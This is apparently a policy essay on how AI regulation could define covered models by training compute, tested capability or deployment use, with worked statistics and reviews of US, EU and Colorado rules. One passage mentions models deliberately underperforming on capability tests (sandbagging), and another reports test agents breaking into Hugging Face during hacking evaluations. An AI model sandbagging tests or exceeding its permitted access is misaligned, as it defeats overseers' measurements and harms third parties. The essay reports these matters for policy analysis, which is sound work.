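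The best current estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is higher, at about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on their capability scale, then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so they could isolate the effect of compute. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 points. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models and found that better methods added about 0.30 points a year, as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have added.

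The step involving Llama is the weak one because it rests on 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, so their result doesn't rule out the older figure.

Their estimate also leaves out distilled models and tracks the frontier, whereas a regulator may care more about developers who are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to measure catch-up progress by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. (MIRI favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.) The 60× figure is an average with subjective weights. The median across capability levels is 16× per year, still far above the other estimates.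 Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, since it includes the benefits of distillation, but 60× looks too high to base a law on.

### How long does a threshold last?

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time it takes for a capability to become ten times cheaper in compute is

t = ln 10 / ln g

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.3 / 1.1). A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when a law passed would take 10^25 about two years later.

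| Yearly gain | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.3×10^25 |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 3.7×10^24 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 4.6×10^23 |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.0×10^23 |

If a threshold drifts twofold a year, it could go three years between revisions without drifting by more than a factor of ten. At sixfold a year, it drifts that far in about 15 months, which is as long as the European Commission has already spent considering a change to its own threshold.

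Model B, an open-weight model, nearly matches last year's best models at hacking, and its training compute fits the faster rates of improvement. If last year's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train, B's 8×10^24 was 12.5 times less. Better methods alone would need over two years to achieve that reduction if they cut the compute required threefold a year, and about 17 months if they cut it sixfold. B's developer did it in one year, partly by distilling a stronger model.

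These calculations assume that good methods spread. Companies slow that spread by keeping some methods secret, though published research and distillation speed it up.

They also assume a steady rate, which AI systems may change. Developers already use their models to speed up their own research, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that work on algorithms may be among the first kinds of research that AI automates. Tadepalli models what happens if AI speeds up AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. In the model, progress accelerates only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed for those tasks falls quickly enough. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration.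 The rate of efficiency gains accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related legal problem. A company could use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a new model with that design and stay below the threshold. A legislature could cover the new model because of its origin, but it would then have to decide whether the rule still applies when people did half of the work, or when the new model discovers yet another design.

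One possible fix is "effective compute", which Heim and Koessler consider. It multiplies a model's training compute by a measure of how efficient its methods are. But the regulator would have to choose the multiplier. After three years it would be 27 if efficiency improved threefold a year and 216 if it improved sixfold, so two honest estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of eight. The regulator would also need to know which methods a developer used, and developers guard that information closely.

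### The largest runs gain too

Developers of the largest models can also use better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher capability with its existing budget. The developer with the most compute therefore tends to reach a new capability first and to have advanced further by the time a smaller developer reaches it.

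Suppose a frontier company reaches some dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a second company never uses more than 10^25. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the second company reaches the same capability after 2.1 years. If the largest runs meanwhile grow fivefold a year, the frontier company will by then be training with about 3×10^27 FLOP and methods that are ten times as efficient. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered every frontier model during those two years but none of the second company's models, including the one that reached the dangerous capability.

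Some evidence suggests that large training runs benefit more from new methods than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that retrained older designs with and without later improvements. For very small runs (about 10^16 FLOP), a decade of progress made training perhaps 20 times more efficient, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for the field as a whole. Most of the gain came from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. This helps explain why hobbyists haven't caught up. It is less reassuring about a company training at 10^25 FLOP, because its runs are a billion times larger than the small runs and big enough to get most of the benefit.

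Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that a compute threshold misses some capable models, but it still captures the leading ones, as its defenders say. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold lawmakers set now. They object that many less remarkable models will exceed it too.

Whether finding the leaders is enough depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose compute spending stays fixed with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both get better chips and methods, so the effective compute of the first grows by some factor a each year, and that of the second by a larger factor b. If both start from C₀, the gap between them on a measure of performance P after t years is

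P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

If P has a ceiling, as a success rate does, the gap eventually disappears. If it has no ceiling, the gap generally lasts, unless P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Chess shows both cases. The best engines may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat any human, so more compute no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat humans.

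Many of the misuse risks that frontier laws address stop growing much once models reach a certain capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a better model adds little to the danger, and in time developers with modest budgets will have models that can do it. Other risks depend on how a model compares with the best available. An attacker who has to get past defenders with frontier models, for example, needs something close to a frontier model too. Compute thresholds suit these relative risks better. Even where developers with modest budgets eventually catch up, the gap can widen first, so a compute threshold may give years of warning.

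### What tests on thousands of models show

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked whether compute still predicts performance. They gathered scores on six tests for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, nearly all open-weight. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which shows roughly what developers could achieve with that much compute after fine-tuning. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

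They then fitted this ceiling on older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This was a fairly easy test, because the newer models came from the quarter right after the older ones, and at threefold a year, efficiency improves by only about 1.3 times in a quarter. A ceiling that didn't use compute also did fairly well, missing the target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the compute-based ceiling.

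In a tougher second check, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 more open models, some from as late as March 2026, a year after the data for the original ceiling ended. The original ceiling was still above the best scores on most tests. The main exception was a set of hard maths problems, on which the ceiling kept rising, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

Small models show the same split. Over the whole period, the best expected score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the maths problems. It reached only 52% on a broad test of academic knowledge, where larger models kept a clear lead. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning and distillation can teach a small model to reason, but it has less room to store facts.

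Most of the dispute about compute may come down to this difference. The critics' best examples, o1-mini and o3-mini, come from maths and coding. Hacking is similar because a computer can check whether an attack worked, so compute is probably a poor guide to Model B's hacking ability, its most worrying skill. Helping someone make a biological weapon may depend more on specialised knowledge, in which case compute would still be a better guide to that ability. However, none of the six tests measured either ability. The study also counts only the pre-training compute of each base model, so any gain from reinforcement learning or a stronger teacher shows up as a higher score for the same compute.

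### What efficiency gains do to the other triggers

Rules based on use hardly depend on training compute. An employer that screens job applicants with AI owes them the same care whether the model took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26 to train, so the duties attached to Model C would stay the same if its developer could train it with a tenth of the compute. The rules might still cover more employers over time, because AI is getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three.

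A trigger based on a company's spending has much the same weakness as one based on compute. It continues to cover the leading companies because they keep spending more, but it misses a small firm that, on a small budget, reaches a dangerous capability the leaders reached a year earlier.

A capability threshold keeps its meaning because a model that can find and exploit a serious flaw in a bank's software is as dangerous when trained with 10^24 FLOP as with 10^26. A good test would catch it either way, and would also catch Model B, which the EU and California compute thresholds both miss. But more developers cross a fixed capability line every year. Chips give about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, and if methods also improve threefold, the cost of training a model to a given level falls almost fourfold. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today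 would cost under $7 million in two years. Many more companies, and some universities, could then afford to cross the line, and somebody would have to test their models to find out which ones did.

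## How would a capability threshold work?

A capability threshold covers a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. To apply such a rule, someone has to name the harm, choose tasks that stand in for it, get the model to perform its best on them, set the score that triggers the rule and decide who makes the final judgment. Companies and security agencies have made most of these decisions so far, and legislatures have made very few.

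### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

"Cyberattack" is too broad a harm for a threshold, because almost any model that writes code can help an attacker a little. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a more specific definition for the highest cyber level in the company's framework for deciding which models need special safeguards. A model reaches that level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every step. A model doesn't qualify if it can only exploit already published flaws or if it needs an expert to correct its mistakes.

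Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they build substitutes, such as a copy of a company's network or a program with a flaw they already know about. A copied network usually has no security staff watching it, so a model that succeeds there may be less dangerous than the result suggests. But testers may also give the model fewer tools or less time than a criminal gang would, so a model that fails the test may still be dangerous.

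Biological capability is harder to test because testers can't ask a model's users to make a pathogen. Instead, they use written questions about laboratory problems, or compare how well novices carry out a harmless procedure with and without the model. Researchers call the difference in performance uplift, but haven't settled how to measure it. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

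The tasks also have to stay secret, because a model trained on them may have memorised the answers. This is a good reason to classify a government's test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide what the tests are for or what score crosses the threshold.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

To measure a model's hacking ability, serious testers use a version that doesn't refuse, give it a hacker's tools, let it try many times and adjust the instructions when it gets stuck. Asking a released model each question only once can underestimate its ability, because it will often refuse to write an attack. A refusal shows that its safeguards worked that time, not that it lacks the skill.

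A capability test score means little unless the rule also fixes the tools, number of attempts and budget allowed in the test. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may still pass a test that allows fifty. Ideally the budget would match what a plausible attacker would spend, but regulators can only guess at that.

Even careful testers can underestimate a model's capabilities. Users may find better ways to draw them out after release, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the areas for which the company is still developing tests. A developer that wants to avoid a licence also has little reason to test thoroughly.

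Success on a well-designed test is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails to break into a test network might have succeeded with better tools. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level of capability that worries them and by repeating the tests. In its first safety framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

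### What a score of 17 out of 40 shows

Suppose a regulator decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Testers can't try every task, so they choose 40, and the model completes 17, or 42.5%. That is below the threshold, but the score depends partly on luck in which tasks the testers chose and how each attempt went.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common formula for it (the Wilson interval) is

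(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.425 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 29% to 58%. The line at 50% falls inside it, so the test doesn't settle which side the model is on. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would complete 17 tasks or fewer about a fifth of the time.

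With 40 tasks, the whole confidence interval lies below 50% only if the model completes 13 or fewer, and above 50% only if it completes 27 or more. A score from 14 to 26 is inconclusive, so the law has to specify whether a model in that range counts as over the threshold.

If the law covers every model that the test can't show is below the line, a model that completes 14 tasks is covered. That builds in a safety margin, but a model whose true success rate is only 35% would be covered more than half the time. If the regulator must instead show that a model is over the line, a model must complete at least 27 tasks to be covered, and one with a true rate of 60% would avoid coverage nearly four times out of five. The first rule seems reasonable where coverage means more testing, but it is harder to defend where coverage means that a company can't release its product.

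More tasks would narrow the interval. The same 42.5% on a little over 170 tasks would put the whole interval below the line. But experts need a long time to build good tasks, and if ten tasks depend on the same trick, testers learn little more from them than from one.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for poor elicitation. If a second team gave the model better tools and it completed 24 tasks, the best estimate would rise to 60%, above the 50% threshold. The new interval, about 45% to 74%, would still include 50%.

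If a legal duty depended on a capability threshold, the law would need to specify whether the duty began when a developer could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold or when the developer concluded that it had. For OpenAI's Astra model, these points were more than three weeks apart. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

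### The lines that companies draw for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

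Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar documents in early 2025. On biology, all three companies asked roughly whether the model would give substantial help to people with limited training or resources. They differed more on hacking. OpenAI's High level covered models that removed bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets. Google DeepMind's threshold covered models that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by at least a factor of ten. Anthropic had no formal hacking threshold and treated hacking as a subject to investigate. The same model could therefore have crossed OpenAI's hacking threshold but not Google DeepMind's, or the reverse.

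None of these definitions includes a score. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a number, but applying it requires an estimate of what an attack costs today. A company collects test results and expert opinions, and its leaders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold.

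California has given these private thresholds some legal force. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. Compute and revenue determine which companies the law covers, but each company sets its own capability thresholds. Companies can therefore update their thresholds as quickly as the tests change. However, a company can also revise a threshold that its next model would cross, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

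### Executive Order 14409

The US government began to set its own capability threshold in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to a new class of models that find software flaws very quickly, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects classified networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

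The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". It also says the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

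The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House decided not to publish the final version. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people at White House briefings said the framework covers closed models, not open-weight ones, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either term. They also said that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

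If these accounts are right, the framework is vaguer than the order. The order bases coverage on one ability, hacking, which the NSA measures with one set of tests. The framework's "national security risks" could include almost anything, and whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on what other companies have built. In practice, the tests may still largely determine which models are covered, but outsiders can't tell.

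Even companies inside the process have little guidance. Axios reported in September that officials had shown the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely on memory. One person summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for a company with a record-breaking model, but it doesn't help one whose model is a few months behind the leaders. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that firms outside the meetings wouldn't volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme.

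Attempts to get the text through the courts have produced little. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records with nearly all the substance blacked out. In early November, officials refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

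### Is it a licence in practice?

The government had influenced a release before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. OpenAI said it told the government who the partners were, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the government as vetting them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

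Conner expands on the charge of de facto licensing in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because other developers could see what happened to a company that displeased the administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

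There are good reasons to doubt the label. No law required OpenAI to wait before it launched widely, and a company can agree to a request because it thinks the request sensible. A commentary in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped it. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

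Still, OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The largest developers seem to face a de facto licence requirement, though the law does not impose one. In some ways a real licence would be better for them, since it would come with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal.

The preview is poor evidence for or against capability thresholds. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 five weeks before the deadline for defining a covered model. Officials were reacting to what a particular model could do, and no rule had set a threshold in advance.

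### Can a secret test give fair notice?

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the review will apply, which they currently can't do.

The proposed remedy is for the government to keep its test questions secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the steps the NSA director follows to reach a decision. It would also publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. If the review ran past its deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

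A company that knew the published standard could still try to train a model to fall just short of it. But it would have to do so without knowing the test questions, and a model that is worse at finding flaws overall is also less useful to customers who pay for help fixing their software. The gain in certainty seems worth that risk. Developers near the threshold would still need to know whether an unclear score counts as above or below it.

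### Europe's power to designate

The EU has the opposite combination: public criteria that leave room for judgement. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it uses Article 51(1)(b) to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
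- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Of the criteria in the Annex, only the evaluations measure capability directly. The Annex assigns no weights to the criteria, and the only number it gives is the 10,000 users, so a company can read the list and still not know whether its model will be designated. If it is, the company gets reasons it can dispute, and it can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation.

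It isn't clear whether the Commission has ever used this power. The Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so any designation should eventually become public. But the criteria for designation had become a lower priority for the Commission by February 2026, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only that August. For now, developers below the compute threshold have a good idea of what the Commission may consider but little idea of when it will assess their models.

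### Within a year of the best

The EU's "most advanced" and the White House's "state-of-the-art" both describe a model relative to its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of leading developers, makes the comparison more exact. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if that model or system is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities.

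Suppose a model counts as frontier if it scores at least as high on some index as the best model did a year earlier. If the best model scored 60 a year ago and the best today scores 75, the threshold is 60 now and will be 75 next year. A model that scores 65 is covered this year and exempt next year, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

A moving threshold covers only developers near the front, whereas more developers cross a fixed one every year. It also doesn't require developers' secret compute figures, since people can test released models. But a company's obligations then depend on what its competitors release. Brundage and colleagues add that very few models would count if progress slowed. In the example, if next year's best model scored only 76, the threshold would be 75 and almost everyone would be exempt.

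Whether exempting older models is a flaw depends on the danger. A moving threshold works fairly well for hacking, since attackers have to get past defenders who have newer models. It is a poor fit for biological weapons, because the help an old model gives a novice stays just as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also note that some specialised models could be dangerous despite scoring poorly on general tests, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

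### When the harm comes before release

A model can't be tested before it is trained, so its test results can't be used to decide whether the training run may start. As a partial solution, defenders of capability thresholds propose testing unfinished versions during training and forecasting a model's results from those of earlier models. Another partial solution is to use compute to decide which training runs need monitoring.

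Timing matters because a model can cause harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Axios reported that the break-in and the later release of Astra led to calls for public reporting of such incidents.

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, because the harm happened during the kind of test meant to show whether a model is dangerous. Any duty to contain the agents had to begin before the test, so it couldn't depend on the result and would need an earlier trigger, such as training compute or the previous model's scores.

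The White House framework does little about the period before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios's sources in August. A month later, Axios reported that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report pre-release incidents, and that state laws didn't cover the Hugging Face incident either. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

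The incident is a reason to treat such tests as hazardous and give them their own safety rules. They are still worth running, because without them OpenAI would have learned about these skills later, possibly from its customers.

### Who would run the tests?

An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether a model crosses a compute threshold, but testing for a capability threshold requires people who can make a model perform at its best, and there aren't many of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations, including government institutes, have perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, has between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has 15 to 20.

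The main US government testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is also small. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until a recent renaming replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, including a loan, and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none.

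Testing bodies face obstacles besides money. The American centre has some of Washington's best technical staff, and it tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department acted against it. But Transformer reports that the centre's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

More funding would be a fairly easy fix. A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million for the centre, ten times its regular budget. Private auditors could do part of the work, as Brundage and colleagues propose. But companies choose their evaluators and control access to future models, so an auditor has a reason to play down unfavourable findings.

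The number of models to test matters as much as the number of testers. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model, and a few hundred specialists could plausibly test all of those in depth. They couldn't test every model in depth if the threshold were fixed, because more models would cross it as training costs fell. A capability threshold without a quick initial screen would therefore need far more testers each year, or much shallower tests.

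### Where the four models fall

| Model | Fixed line on hacking tests | White House framework, as reported | EU designation below 10^25 | Within a year of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed, 3×10^26 FLOP | Almost certainly covered | Covered if its developer takes part | Unnecessary, as it exceeds 10^25 | Yes, if it performs as its compute suggests |
| B: open-weight, strong at hacking | Depends on the line and the margin | Excluded | Unlikely | Just misses |
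| C: B, fine-tuned to screen job applicants | Probably the same as B | Not covered | Very unlikely | No |
| D: protein design | Not covered | Not covered | Not a general-purpose model | No |

People could still argue over Model A if its developer used all that compute badly, but tests are good at correcting that kind of mistake.

Model B is nearly as good at hacking as the best models of a year ago. If the government set its threshold at the level those models had reached, B would fall just below it, and could easily be the model that completes 17 tasks out of 40. A safety margin would bring B within the threshold. Under the relative definition, B falls just short now and further short every month. In Europe, wide use by businesses might count in favour of designating B, but a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many businesses use it.

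Model C inherits B's skills, so a strict reading would require a 20-person firm to undergo a national security review for software that sorts job applications. A sensible rule would require testing B once, and testing modified versions only if the modification was meant to improve a dangerous skill or plausibly did. Even then, the hacking test would not measure whether C treats job applicants fairly.

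Model D scores zero on any hacking test and poorly on any general one, since it can't hold a conversation. Only a test of biological design would show whether it is dangerous. The companies' biological thresholds would fit it poorly because they focus on help for people with little training, while D is more likely to help an expert do something new.

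## How would a threshold based on use work?

A threshold based on use applies when somebody uses a model for certain kinds of work, regardless of how much compute went into the model or how well it scores on tests. Model C shows why a legislature might want one. Using it to screen job applicants can put people's livelihoods at risk, but a student newspaper could check its spelling with the same model without that risk.

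### What counts as context

Lawmakers usually start with purpose, listing sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and medical care. But deployment context also includes who bears the consequences, how many people use the system, what it may do without asking permission, and whether it is used only within one organisation.

The people who bear the consequences often aren't users. C may have only two users, the recruiters who read its scores, and thousands of applicants who never touch it, so a law that counted users would miss it. California's new rules on automated decisions count something closer to the people at risk. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they apply to businesses that handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. (They also apply to businesses with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, or that earn over half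 their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.)

The number of users matters more when one failure could affect all of them at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an attack on a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no special ability to cause a catastrophe.

Permissions and autonomy determine how much a system can do before a person can stop it. A model that drafts a bank transfer for a clerk to approve is much less risky than the same model with the bank's passwords. A law could cover any system that moves money or changes live software without a person approving each step. The EU and the American states mostly consider only whether a person reviews the output.

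A law limited to products on sale would not cover internal software such as C. Customers never see C, but the harm falls on outsiders.

### The EU's high-risk test

Under the EU's AI Act, the compute presumption in Article 51 applies to general-purpose models, while Article 6 determines whether a system, meaning a model and the software around it, is "high-risk". The Act excludes military systems and those that exist solely for scientific research, and Article 5 bans a few uses. Any other system can qualify as high-risk in one of two ways.

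The product route has two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU's listed safety laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Amendments in 2026 narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a lift more convenient no longer counts, unless a fault could hurt someone. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), which reproduces the text Parliament adopted, attributes the change to the risk that the old definition would make too many systems high-risk.

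The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as face recognition;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, such as credit, insurance and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- courts and elections.

The annex covers only particular uses within each of these areas. Under employment, it includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, but not ordinary payroll software.

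Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act allows this in four cases. The system might do a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. It might improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It might detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marking, without replacing human judgement. Or it might only prepare material for an assessment, such as by translating documents.

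None of this takes a system out of the high-risk category if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's performance, health, behaviour or the like. A tool that ranks job applicants does this, so C stays high-risk.

The provider applies the test to its own system. If it decides that an Annex III system is exempt, it has to write down why before releasing it and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the reasoning later. A provider that wants to avoid the duties therefore has some room to understate what its system does, but a customer's advertisement or a rejected applicant's complaint could contradict its written account.

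### Who owes what, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. For most Annex III uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system, without needing official approval. Outside assessment is mainly for products and some biometric systems, so "high-risk" status in Europe is usually closer to registration with safety duties than to a licence.

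The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private ones, including those that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

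Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, require the original provider to give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

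The amendments also kept a rule that a high-risk provider and the company supplying its model must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The firm behind C would therefore need an agreement with the developer of B, even if it had just downloaded the model.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates now in force:

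| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI for sexual images made without consent and for child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 had published only one, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each provider of a hiring tool, for example, has to work out for itself what "accurate enough" means.

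### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to guard against discrimination, with duties that included risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026), and replaced it in May.

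The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that uses personal data to "materially influence" a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

The risk programmes and impact assessments are gone. From 1 January 2027 a deployer must instead tell people that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and request a review by a trained human with the power to overturn the result, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations.

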